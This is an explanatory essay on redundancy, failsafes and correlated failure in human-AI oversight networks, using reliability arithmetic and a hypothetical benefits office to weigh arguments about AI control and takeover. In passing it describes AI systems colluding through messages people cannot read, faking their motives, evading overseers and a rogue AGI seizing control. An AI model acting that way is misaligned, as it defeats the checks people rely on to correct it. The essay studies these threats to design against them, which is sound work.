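# Redundancy, failsafes and correlated failure in distributed human-AI systems

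## Redundancy, failsafes and common causes: the basic ideas

A distributed human-AI system is a set of people, organisations and AI systems that share a task or monitor one another, with no single part in charge of the whole. Examples include a hospital where radiologists and diagnostic software read the same scans, and a bank whose fraud filters, staff and regulators check the same payments. Some writers on AI expect safety to come mainly from such networks, where many people and machines with overlapping roles catch one another's errors and fix what goes wrong. Critics answer that the parts have so much in common that the whole network can fail at once. Others think that combining imperfect systems, however many, can't make up for not knowing how to build a safe one.

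The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about reliability engineering, a much older subject that deals with how often machines fail and how to arrange them so that a failure does less harm. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the process industries worked out most of the concepts, along with simple arithmetic for telling when an extra protection helps.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

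Redundancy means having more than one part able to do a job, so that one part can fail without the job failing. In the Boeing 777, a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. When three computers work on the same command, two that agree can outvote one that has gone wrong. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths as well as the computers. If only the computers had been tripled, all three would have depended on one power supply.

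A failsafe puts a system into a safe state when it fails. In the spring brake of a heavy lorry, compressed air holds the brake off against a strong spring. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the spring applies the brake, stopping the lorry even if nobody notices the leak. A failsafe requires a safe state that the system can reach. A stationary lorry is usually safe, but an airliner at cruising height cannot be made safe by switching off its controls, so aircraft designers rely heavily on redundancy.

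Defence in depth means using several different protections in sequence, each meant to stop what the previous one missed. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows a plant with a process shutdown system backed up by an emergency shutdown system, each with its own sensors, logic and valves. A second copy of the process shutdown system would add redundancy but not defence in depth, which requires a different kind of protection.

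Adaptability is the ability to rearrange a system after something has gone wrong. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, IBM, 1976) describes how the crew could reassign a failed computer's data lines, or reload its program from mass memory while the shuttle coasted in orbit. The crew's ability to make these changes is distinct from the redundancy that the extra computers provide.

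A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A lorry with a single spring brake is failsafe but has no redundancy. This matters for AI because people often use an argument for one property to support a claim about another. For example, even if humans and AI systems adapt well to surprises, they may still make the same mistakes as each other.

### A benefits office

In a hypothetical city office, an AI system drafts a decision on each housing support claim from the claimant's documents. A second AI system checks the draft, then a caseworker reads the file and signs the decision. Some weeks later, an outside auditor samples the signed decisions and can have wrong ones reversed. The second AI, the caseworker and the auditor are all checks. A check is any human or AI part of the system that can catch, stop or undo another part's error.

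Together they form a defence in depth. Running two copies of the checking AI, in case one crashed, would be redundancy. A rule that existing payments continue unchanged whenever a check breaks down would be a failsafe, though people could argue about whether that state is safe, since it protects the tenant but costs the city money if the claim is bad. When a supervisor notices a wave of odd refusals after a change in the law and has staff process those claims by hand, the office is adapting.

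### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose that each of the three checks misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a wrong decision in the auditor's sample is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 such errors, the checking AI lets 100 through, the caseworker signs 10 of those and the auditor passes 1. A wrong decision outside the sample meets only the first two checks, so the chance that both miss it is 1%. With n independent checks that each miss a fraction p of errors, the joint miss rate is pⁿ. Overlapping protections are attractive because several mediocre checks seem to combine into an excellent one.

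The calculation holds only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the probability of one missing an error is the same whether or not the other missed it. In general, as Rausand and Lundteigen set out, the probability that both fail is the probability that one fails multiplied by the probability that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose the caseworker and the checking AI each miss 10% of all errors, but the caseworker misses 50% of those the AI missed, perhaps because both find the same badly scanned payslips hard to read. Then 5% of errors get past both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. Their separate records would not reveal this, because each would still show a 10% miss rate. Dependence can also make the pair better than independent checks, if the caseworker is best at catching the errors the AI tends to miss. The worry, though, is correlated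 failure, where parts fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The most popular model of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. It represents each barrier between a hazard and its victim as a slice of cheese, and the barrier's weaknesses as holes in the slice. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarises the model as one in which the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all happen to line up. Read that way, the model is another form of the pⁿ calculation.

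According to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency, barriers in health care fail together distressingly often, and more often than they would if their weaknesses were independent. It describes a hurried X-ray technologist who mislabels a film or hangs it backwards, a hurried surgeon who does not notice, and staff who rush the routine of marking the operation site on the patient's body. These are separate barriers, but hurry weakens all of them at once.

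Perneger also surveyed 85 quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well, and found that they interpreted its parts quite differently. When asked how to make a system safer, they could choose more than one answer. 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. In the terms used here, plugging a hole lowers p and adding a slice raises n. The questionnaire had no option for keeping the holes from lining up.

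### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect makes several parts fail at once. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the term still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. They consider Smith and Watson's 1980 definition perhaps the most comprehensive. Among other things, it requires that several parts fail within the same critical period and because of a single underlying defect or physical phenomenon. It excludes cascades, in which a failure spreads between linked parts.

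A common cause combines a root cause, which is the basic fault, with a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that fault. In one example from the slides, two pressure sensors share a tap, the small pipe through which they sense the pressure. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor can measure the pressure, even if both are in working order. The solids are the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen list other coupling factors, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. The corresponding term in a distributed human-AI system is "shared dependency", which means something several parts rely on, such as a model, a data source, a supplier or a belief. A shared dependency can become a common cause.

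The benefits office has plenty of these. Suppose its manual gives last year's income limit, and the drafting AI, the checking AI, the caseworker and the auditor all work from the manual. They will all agree on the wrong limit. Correcting the manual removes the root cause. Having the auditor work from the statute instead removes a coupling, and would also protect against mistakes in the manual that nobody has found yet. Less visibly, the two AI systems may share a base model, which is a large trained AI model on which companies build many different products.

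To put a number on shared causes, many engineers use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. They split the failures of each part into a fraction b (usually written β) that has a shared cause and a remainder, 1 − b, that strikes each part independently. One can read b as the share of a part's failures that are common-cause failures, or as the probability that a given failure, once it has happened, is one of them. In the model a shared cause always takes out every part. For three checks that each miss a fraction p of errors this gives

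joint miss rate ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)³

The term bp covers the errors that a shared cause hides from everyone, and the cubed term covers those that all three checks miss by separate bad luck. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the shared term is 0.01 and the cubed term is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that independence promised, although nine-tenths of each check's failures are still independent. More checks hardly help:

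| Number of checks | Joint miss rate, independent | Joint miss rate, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |

The joint miss rate can't fall below bp, here 1%, however many auditors the office hires. Only a change in p or b moves that floor. Starting from three checks, adding a fourth lowers the joint miss rate from 1.07% to 1.007%, while halving b lowers it to about 0.59% and halving p to about 0.51%. The original three checks do as well as just under two independent ones, a figure called the effective number of checks.

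Shared causes matter more when the individual checks are good. If each check missed only 1% of errors, three independent checks would miss one in a million. With b still at 0.1, the floor is one in a thousand, so assuming independence would understate the miss rate by a factor of a thousand, rather than ten.

Rausand and Lundteigen name expert judgement, checklists and data from use as sources of b for industrial equipment. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores a system on eight factors. Operating procedures carry the most weight, ahead of the physical separation of the parts, so even for machinery the habits of the people around it matter a good deal. The worst score on every factor gives a b of 0.30, and the best gives 0.001. The checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of control systems, has 37 questions and gives a b between 0.5% and 5%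 for the logic unit and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The b of 0.1 in the example is therefore at the top of the range for sensors and final elements. The slides also report complaints that designers find many of this checklist's questions ambiguous and that its scores are not explained.

The beta-factor model is crude in one important respect, because it assumes that a shared cause makes every check fail. An out-of-date manual may mislead both AI systems and the caseworker but not an auditor who consults the statute, and in that case bp overestimates the probability that all four fail. Engineers have finer models, such as the binomial failure rate model of 1977, in which a shock may disable some parts and leave others running, but these need more data. The beta-factor model is still used because it needs only one extra number, which is usually enough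 to show that a calculation assuming independence greatly underestimates the risk of joint failure.

### Votes and the weakness of the voter

So far, any single check could stop a wrong decision, but checks also raise false alarms. If each of the three independently objects to 10% of *correct* drafts, at least one will object to 27% of them, and staff will have to review those drafts needlessly. The office could instead stop a draft only when at least two checks object, which reduces needless stops to 2.8%. But an error then gets through whenever at least two checks miss it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, up from 0.1% when one objection was enough.

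No voting rule protects a system against failures with a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the average probability that a safety system fails when needed, both for a system that needs one of two channels to work and for one that needs two of three. The common-cause term is the same in both, because their model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Sklaroff describes four Space Shuttle computers that ran identical programs and compared their outputs so that the set could survive hardware failures. A bug in the program would have given all four the same wrong command, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error.

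Voting also adds a new component, which counts the votes. If every decision passes through one voter or coordinator, that component is a single point of failure, and the system can be no more reliable than that component. In the benefits office, it might be the case-management software that collects the three verdicts. If the software records checks that timed out as passes, wrong decisions will go out with three approvals on file even though no one looked at them. The redundancy upstream makes this component harder to suspect.

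The Shuttle's designers dealt with the problem partly by distributing the vote. Each of the four computers sent commands to its own channel of the mechanism that moved a control surface. The mechanism summed the forces from the four channels, so if one computer was faulty, the other three channels pushed against its channel. Sklaroff still counts faults in the redundancy-management logic as critical, and requires each computer to run a test program to find them. The designers also did not want to rely on a failed computer to report its own failure, so they gave the healthy computers a way to force it to indicate that it had failed.

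When only two computers remained, a disagreement showed that one was wrong but not which one. Safety then depended on coverage, the probability of detecting a failure when one occurs. In Sklaroff's analysis, two computers were no safer than one at 50% coverage, but at 100% coverage the risk of losing the set was 5.5 times lower. A second opinion from another AI system has the same limitation if nobody in the office can tell which opinion is right.

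### Repair

The probabilities above describe how a series of checks handles a single error, but how long a fault lasts also matters. In the formulas that Rausand and Lundteigen give for shutdown systems, the common-cause term is bλτ/2, where λ is the rate at which hidden faults appear in a channel and τ is the time between tests. The term is divided by two because a fault that appears at a random time goes undetected for half an interval on average. If the office reviews its manual once a year, a wrong income limit stays in place for about six months; with quarterly reviews, it stays for about six weeks. The shared fault then does a quarter of the damage, even though b is unchanged. The formula assumes a perfect test, which here would mean a reviewer who always recognises the wrong limit.

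Repair can matter as much to reliability as good parts. Many of the Shuttle computers' failures would be temporary glitches that a reload could clear. Sklaroff calculated that if glitches were twice as common as permanent faults, never attempting a reload would cause 16 times as many losses of the whole computer set as reloading continually. Reloading only during the quiet part of the orbit would cause 1.6 times as many.

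Computer engineers have had to relearn some of this. Marc Brooker joined the storage team at Amazon Web Services in 2011, shortly before an outage that took more than two days to fix fully. A colleague later concluded from it that only some forms of redundancy make a service more available. Brooker's *When Redundancy Actually Helps* sets four conditions. The added complexity must not do more harm than the redundancy does good, and the system must be able to run with parts missing. It must reliably detect which parts are healthy. It must also be able to return to full redundancy afterwards, since otherwise the protection works only once. Many offices would fail the second condition. If an office paid for its checking AI by cutting caseworkers, it may not have enough left to do the AI's share when the AI goes down for a week. Brooker describes the same problem in data centres, where the drive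 for efficiency uses up the spare capacity needed when something fails.

### What the positions disagree about

More exactly, the dispute over distributed human-AI systems concerns what one may assume about p, b and repair when the parts are people and AI systems.

For valves and sensors, the answers rest on long experience; the nuclear industry has exchanged data on common-cause failures internationally since 1994. The benefits office has much less to go on. Its p can change overnight with a software update, and may differ greatly between routine claims and unusual ones. Its b depends on facts the office may not have, such as whether two suppliers built on the same base model. Some of its errors are also hard to undo, because a family that lost its flat after a refusal does not get it back when the refusal is reversed months later.

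Perneger remarks that the Swiss cheese model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, and the same is true of the arithmetic above. A fraudster who studies the office, or an AI system that worked against its overseers, would look for something that every check already misses. A miss rate measured on ordinary errors could be badly misleading against such an opponent.

People who trust the network need b to be small, or repair to be quick enough that joint failures do not last. Their critics think b is large and likely to grow as more organisations rely on the same few models. People who want a safe design first doubt that anyone will be able to make repairs after the worst kind of error, in which case even the 0.1% calculated by assuming independent failures may be too high.

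## The case for many overlapping human and AI links

Advocates of relying on a network of humans and AIs argue that nobody can write down in advance everything that people value, or foresee every situation in which an AI system will have to act on those values, so any first design will be wrong somewhere. It therefore matters how well a system survives and corrects its errors, and they think a network will do this better than any single system, however carefully built.

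### Why any first design will be wrong somewhere

Suppose the benefits office pays support to a "household". A claimant's adult son sleeps in her flat four nights a week and buys food but pays no rent. The people who wrote the rules did not anticipate his situation, so even a drafting AI that follows them perfectly has to guess whether he counts as part of her household. A longer rulebook would settle his case but leave others open.

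*Gaming the Future*, by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, applies the economic problem of incomplete contracts to AI. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, notes that a contract could in theory specify what each party must do in every state of the world, but drafting it would cost far too much. People therefore leave gaps and rely on shared norms to fill them, but an AI system may not feel bound by those norms. The chapter also points out that a means can become an end. Caring for children evolved because it passes on genes, yet parents love their children for their own sake. An AI system might similarly come to pursue for its own sake something its makers intended as a means.

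Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, finds the same gap in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. People want answers that are both honest and kind, or both helpful and safe, but these goals sometimes conflict, and averaging the rankings hides the conflict. The trained model may also learn to give answers that score well without being good. As it carries out longer tasks by itself, people can review a smaller share of what it does.

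*Align to flourish*, the mission statement of Softmax, a company that studies how agents come to share goals, calls control a "deceptive trap". It argues that control works until the rules or the person at the top is wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets cleverer, so control works best on weak AI, where people need it least. I think most caseworkers would find this too hasty, since someone less clever than the drafting AI may still know better what the city owes a tenant. But the argument does show why a chain of command cannot fix an error made at the top.

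The recent history of AI offers some support. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) imagines the alignment researchers of 2015 having to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. He thinks they would almost certainly have failed, and would not have known where to begin. Developers instead spent several years on trial and error with earlier models and found methods that work reasonably well. However, mistakes on those earlier models could do little damage.

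Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, offer a proof that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general AI. The paper's supplementary information describes a hypothetical agent that runs a computer program internally and settles into stable behaviour only if the program finishes. Anyone with a general method for determining whether agents settle could use it to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do.

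The proof rules out a method that works for every possible agent, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular one, just as they prove things about particular programs. The proof also counts against networks, because whether a group of agents will keep one another in check is also a question about a computation, and no general method can answer it. The claimant's son supports the premise better than Turing's proof does.

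### Another part takes over

If the supplier of the drafting AI withdraws its model, tenants still get their money as long as a second supplier's model can do the drafting or caseworkers still know how to do it. Engineers call this redundancy. Advocates of overlapping human and AI links add an account of how to make people and AI systems interchangeable enough for it to work.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the courtroom as their model. A court can keep working after losing a judge because the role has known duties that someone else can take over. They propose "institutional alignment", which means building digital equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies, with roles and norms that stay the same whoever fills the roles. An agent's identity then matters less than whether it can do what its role requires. In the office,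 managers would write down what a drafter receives, what it must produce and what it may not do, so that any qualified model or person could take over.

A role description has gaps, though, like any other specification. A caseworker may know that one landlord's rent letters are always a month out of date, but nobody has written that down. Substitution works best if people practise it before they need it.

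Millidge applies the same mechanism to successive generations of AI systems. If the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI as capable as people across most tasks), turns out badly, better ones may soon supersede it, giving developers "multiple shots on goal" instead of the single shot they would get in a world with one all-powerful system. His argument holds only if the flawed system is weak enough for others to supersede it and someone notices that it is flawed. A system that is wrong but still running is harder to notice than one that has crashed.

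### Another part notices

Suppose the drafting AI has started to refuse people whose wages vary from week to week. Each refusal looks reasonable on its own, so a caseworker who reads one file at a time is unlikely to spot the problem. An auditor no cleverer than the caseworker might sort a thousand decisions by type of job and find that the office refuses 24% of people with irregular wages and 8% of everyone else.

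Evans and colleagues want governments to build such vantage points deliberately, and name benefits allocation among the decisions that need them. They propose public AI systems with explicit values, such as equity and due process, to check the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups. Without such systems, they say, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

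Someone must also audit the auditors, but if every auditor needs another above it, the chain never ends. Evans and colleagues propose that public systems check private ones and private systems check public ones, so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. In the benefits office, a tenants' association could use its own AI to challenge the auditor's sampling.

Different kinds of check also make up for one another's weaknesses. *Welcome New Players* lists ways to keep an agent honest when delegating a task to it: choosing it carefully, inspecting its internal workings, limiting its actions, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Suppose the supplier earns a fee for every claim that its AI closes. Access limits can stop the AI from reading files it doesn't need, but they cannot stop it from favouring quick refusals. A different fee would remove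 the incentive to do so, and monitoring would show whether the change had worked. Foresight Institute concludes that "individually breakable parts" can make a much stronger whole. This is another form of defence in depth, with incentives as one of the layers.

### No part has enough power to do the worst

The office could let the drafting AI stop at most 20 existing payments a day without a caseworker's signature. If the AI wrongly classifies 5,000 tenants as no longer entitled, and staff take ten working days to find the fault, 200 households lose a payment. Without the cap, all 5,000 might lose one on the first day. The cap limits the harm even before anyone notices a fault, so it is useful against unexpected faults. It also slows the office down when the AI is right, for instance about a large fraud.

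Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept that drawback, and write that "Friction is a feature, not a bug". Their model is the United States Constitution. They see James Madison, who helped write it, as facing an alignment problem, because he had to build a powerful institution out of people he could not trust to be good. Madison and his colleagues gave each official little more power than the job required and set institutions against one another. They aimed mainly to prevent tyranny, not to design the best possible government. The book recommends the same aim for AI, since the worst futures are so bad that avoiding them would be a great success. Evans and colleagues write that "Power must check power", and appeal to the same founders.

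The historical argument is suggestive, but it draws on constitutions that people still admire, which are the ones that held. Madison's institutions were also made up of people, who find it hard to conceal their motives for long. The book describes this difference as frightening, since future AI systems may be able to fake their motives without limit.

Worldwide, the mechanism requires that no AI system, and nobody who owns one, becomes strong enough to overpower everyone else. Millidge sees some hope of this because other powers can see when one of them is pulling ahead and unite against it, as players do in strategy games. A leader that could beat each rival singly may still lose to several together. Whether it does depends largely on how long its head start is compared with the time it needs to double its capability. If both are three months, the leader is twice as capable as its nearest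 rival when that rival starts to grow in the same way, and a coalition of a few could match it. If the doubling time is one week, the same head start gives 13 doublings, a factor of more than 8,000, which a coalition could not realistically match. Millidge leans towards slow doubling, because training a successor commonly takes three to six months and new chips and power supplies arrive at a human pace, but he says that confident predictions here are foolhardy.

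A rogue system can be dangerous even if it is not a leader. According to Millidge, whether the rest can contain it depends on how easy attack is compared with defence. If attack is much easier, a single misaligned AGI could do immense damage or take over. If defence is at least as easy, a population with enough well-behaved AI systems could contain it and shut it down, much as societies live with a minority of criminals.

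Spreading power might also make people less afraid. *Welcome New Players* warns that a state which expects a rival's AI to conquer the world has reason to strike first, even if it is mistaken. Similarly, Millidge argues that companies have less reason to cut corners where nobody can win everything, because a company that arrives a few months late loses little more than market share. But he also notes that safeguards that stop a misaligned AI from seizing control would stop a well-aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals. They also push the world towards having many powers, which may be more dangerous than having one.

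### The network learns and rearranges itself

Once the office knows that it has been refusing people with irregular wages, it can send their claims to two experienced caseworkers and ask the auditor to sample more of these claims. It can also add a question to the form and have the supplier retrain the model. After a few years of such repairs, the office may be able to handle cases that its founders did not foresee.

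Advocates differ most over what drives this learning. Softmax thinks it is the growth of a shared goal. Liver cells and muscle cells do different work, but they all serve the health of the organism. The company calls this "organic alignment" and hopes to reproduce it among AI agents, starting with small groups in simple simulated games. If a group learns to act as one, it becomes a single larger agent in the next round, and the company plans to repeat the cycle until agents can join with people. Evolution aligned cells this way, which shows that the method can work but not that it is the best one, because evolution could not produce a top-down design for comparison.

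Emmett Shear, a founder of Softmax, has accepted that organic alignment can fail, and says its failures look like cancer, whereas failures of hierarchy look like coups. Every agent has to keep aligning itself and any step can go wrong, so the whole also needs something like an immune system. An AI that sought to take over everything would be a cancer in this sense. A critic asked whether this works only if attack is not too much easier than defence. Shear answered that a body needs both well-behaved cells and an immune system, which seems to concede that it does. If attackers have a large advantage, the immune system gives a false sense of security.

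Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also borrows from biology. In symbiogenesis, separate organisms merge into a new one, as when an ancient cell took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Tang hopes that communities and their AI systems can combine in a similar way, and that these unions will be more stable than looser partnerships, which one member may come to dominate. Each community would have a limited AI steward that cares for that community alone and is loyal to the relationships between its members. Disputes between communities would go to a slightly higher level, but no single authority would sit above them all.

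Giving each community its own limited AI steward is one answer to the problem of specifying values. Nobody can say what is good for everyone, but Tang thinks it is fairly easy to work out what is good for one small community. A steward for the tenants of one estate could learn that a missed payment in December does more harm there than one in June. If a further step in AI looked unsafe, well-coordinated communities could decline to take it. It is unclear whether stewards could stay limited while others built AI without limits and profited from it.

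Competition can also drive a network to learn and adapt, though not necessarily in people's favour. Millidge's keynote *when does competition lead to recognisable values* (2025) describes frequency-dependent selection, in which the other species come under pressure to evolve against one that becomes very common. Its advantage shrinks, and many species survive. AI systems might hold down a dominant rival in the same way. But Millidge has also argued that AI systems that put effort into helping people may lose ground to those that put everything into growth, so a population that starts out friendly could become less so. Readers of the keynote added that machines might learn to trust and cooperate with one another and leave people out, much as corporations make agreements without anyone caring about corporations for their own sake.

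For this reason, Chai's rule of design is more useful to the office than any biological comparison. Chai holds that no institution can abolish self-interest or guarantee the best result, and that a good design can at most penalize misalignment and make it detectable and correctable. Chai applies this rule inside a single AI, whose modules for tasks such as reasoning and knowledge would compete for computing resources. A module that misbehaved would lose some of its share. People would still decide which modules exist, set the rules of competition and monitor the whole system, because Chai thinks they cannot hand these jobs over to it.

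The office designs for correctability by making certain decisions before anyone knows what will go wrong. It keeps the reasons for each refusal, so that staff can later find every claim that the same mistake affected. It waits two weeks before putting a refusal into effect. It also keeps last month's version of the drafting AI ready to run and gives a named person the authority to switch back to it. These measures make errors easier to undo, although they don't prevent them.

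### How alike should the parts be?

Softmax wants its agents to share a goal, whereas Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want a population whose members pursue different goals, including some that are not human goals. They call this "agentic neurodivergence". According to *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026), the intended result is that no system dominates and that others counterbalance any system that becomes harmful.

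The numerical argument for this is in the supplement. If independent agents have "orthogonal objectives" (unrelated goals), the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, as in the earlier pⁿ calculation. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Adding agents lowers the first probability and raises the second. Diversity therefore makes people safer only if a few good agents can restrain the bad ones, which again depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

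Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran an experiment in which AI models debated ten ethical topics, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature even if that meant radical changes to human civilisation. In one set-up, models they class as proprietary, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated one another while a human expert in AI ethics tried to unsettle them. In the other, the debaters were openly available models, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to argue for contrary or extreme positions. The challengers, human or AI, stepped in 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through a debate. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments with an index that combines a comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity, and counted a sharp fall in the index as a change of opinion.

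The proprietary models seldom changed their opinions, while the open models often did. The open models' comments fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning, and the paper takes this variety as evidence of resilience.

The experiment is too limited to support that. It measured variety of opinion, and no agent had the chance to do harm or to stop another from doing it. The open models also became more varied largely because the two subversive agents led others to accept or tolerate their arguments and to take riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. One set-up had a human challenger and the other had two AI challengers, so the challengers may partly explain the difference in results. King's College London suggests that the rigid models would be harder to correct once they had gone wrong. That may be true, but the debates mainly tested how easily a challenger could push a model away from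 accepted values, which is a different task from bringing one back. If other agents can easily correct a model, they may also be able to corrupt it easily.

The benefits office would want its people and AI systems to have some shared goals and some different ones. If they all shared the goal of paying tenants quickly, they would seldom conspire against tenants, but they might all overlook the same fraud. If their goals were unrelated, their errors might differ, but nothing would keep them committed to the job. Giving each a different duty within an agreed purpose, as Evans and colleagues propose for their public auditors, seems the most workable of these ideas. But different duties may not be enough to make two systems err differently.

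### Six assumptions

The argument as a whole needs six things to be true, at least most of the time.

1. Errors are largely independent. If the second supplier's model misreads the same payslips as the first, switching to it changes nothing, and using it as a checker catches nothing.
2. Some part notices. Someone has to be looking in the right place, with the evidence to tell a wrong decision from a right one. Independent auditors who never sample refusals will miss every wrong refusal.
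3. Whoever notices can act. A caseworker who sees the pattern but has a target of 60 files a day, and no authority to stop the drafting AI, is not much of a check. A tenant who notices needs an appeal that someone will read.
4. Parts do not join in the wrong. Staff may go along with a supplier out of convenience, and AI systems may collude through messages that people cannot read, a possibility that Foresight Institute takes seriously.
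5. Correction outruns spread. If the AI wrongly refuses 100 people a day and the office can reopen only 40 cases a day, the backlog grows by 60 a day until someone removes the fault, even though every single case is correctable.
6. Failures are survivable. The office must still exist after the error, with people able to repair it, and the harm must be of a kind that they can make good or at least outlive.

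The four mechanisms do not need all six equally.

| Mechanism | What it needs most |
|---|---|
| Another part takes over | Independent errors, a part that notices, the power to act |
| Another part notices | Independent errors, a part that notices, the power to act, no joining in |
| No part has enough power to do the worst | Independent errors, no joining in |
| The network learns and rearranges itself | A part that notices, the power to act, correction that outruns spread, survivable failures |

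Limits on power require the least from the people in charge, since a cap of 20 stopped payments a day holds even when nobody is watching. But if fifty offices run the same drafting AI with the same cap, one shared fault can stop 1,000 payments a day without any office exceeding its limit. Learning requires the most from the people in charge, and it depends on having time and survivors. The other mechanisms can provide some of both, because a cap slows the spread of a fault and a working substitute keeps tenants housed while staff look for the cause.

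## The objection that distributed systems share what they depend on

Suppose the benefits office buys each of its checks from a different supplier. One company provides the drafting AI, another provides the checking AI, an agency sends the caseworkers, and an accounting firm does the audit. The four have separate owners, staff and contracts. But both AI suppliers may have built on the same base model and rent space in the same data centre, and the accountants may choose their sample with a third product built on that model. Critics of distributed safety say that many networks have shared dependencies like these. If so, the case for such networks is wrong to assume that their parts make largely independent errors.

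The critics' objection doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Every office has good reason to buy the most accurate product it can afford, and if they all do, many will buy the same one. An office also sees only its own contracts, so it may never learn what it shares with others. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

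Correlated failures are hard to notice, even from inside the system. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes "monoculture collapse", in which every agent makes the same mistake with high confidence and none objects. To a supervisor, this looks the same as several checks correctly approving a claim.

### Five kinds of shared dependency

| What the parts share | Example in the benefits office | What could go wrong everywhere at once |
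|---|---|---|
| Base model and training data | Two suppliers build the drafting AI and the checking AI on one model | Both systems read a zero-hours contract as full-time work |
| Cloud, software and security suppliers | The office and its auditor run the same security program | A bad update stops all their computers on the same morning |
| Tools and evidence sources | Everyone checks wages against one payroll database | An employer's late filing makes a tenant look better paid than she is |
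| Prompts, tests and evaluators | The city approves both AI systems using the same 500 sample claims | Nobody learns how either system handles claims unlike the samples |
| Incentives, rules and beliefs among people | Managers tell caseworkers and auditors alike that fraud is rising | All of them become too ready to refuse doubtful claims |

Brand names are a poor guide to whether two AI systems share the same weaknesses. Bill Hilf, board chair of the AI research institute Ai2, describes three agents that rely on the same base model as "one dependency wearing three hats". Gradient Institute points out that even models from different makers can form a monoculture if the makers used similar data, architectures and techniques.

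Using different models would not protect against errors in a payroll database they all share, just as using different makes of pressure sensor would not help if they shared a blocked tap. Shared tests are easier to overlook, because people think of tests as a way to find faults, not as a source of them. Many companies now use one language model to grade another's work. According to Gradient Institute, a model may give higher marks to its own style of reasoning, so a grader related to the system under test may approve errors it should catch.

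People shared dependencies long before they used AI. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, note that hiring managers with the same social biases will reject similar applicants even without an algorithm. But they also cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could still try a fairer one, but not if every firm used the same biased screening program.

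### When one supplier fails

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update. By Hilf's account it crashed 8.5 million machines worldwide, including some at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, and caused $5.4 billion in losses. CrowdStrike reverted the update within 78 minutes, but recovery took days. The common cause of these failures was software that customers had installed as a layer of defence.

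Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected because it did not run CrowdStrike's software, but the product it used was not necessarily more reliable. Suppose every security supplier sends out one disastrous update in ten years. If 100 airlines all use one supplier, all 100 stop once in the decade. If they divide equally between two suppliers, 50 airlines stop on each of two occasions. The average airline loses as many days either way, but diversity makes the outages more frequent and smaller, so passengers can switch to an airline that is still flying.

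Outages at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 and at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, the following month interrupted services at many companies at once. An outage at an AI provider could do the same to the benefits office if the drafting AI and the checking AI both send every claim to that provider's model. Staff can easily see an outage and start processing claims by hand, but when a shared model misreads contracts, the office keeps running and nobody thinks to start the fallback.

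### How good choices can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is working normally and is more accurate than what it replaced. The usual complaint is that monoculture works well until something unexpected happens.

In their model, several firms want to hire from the same pool of candidates, whose true values they don't know. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

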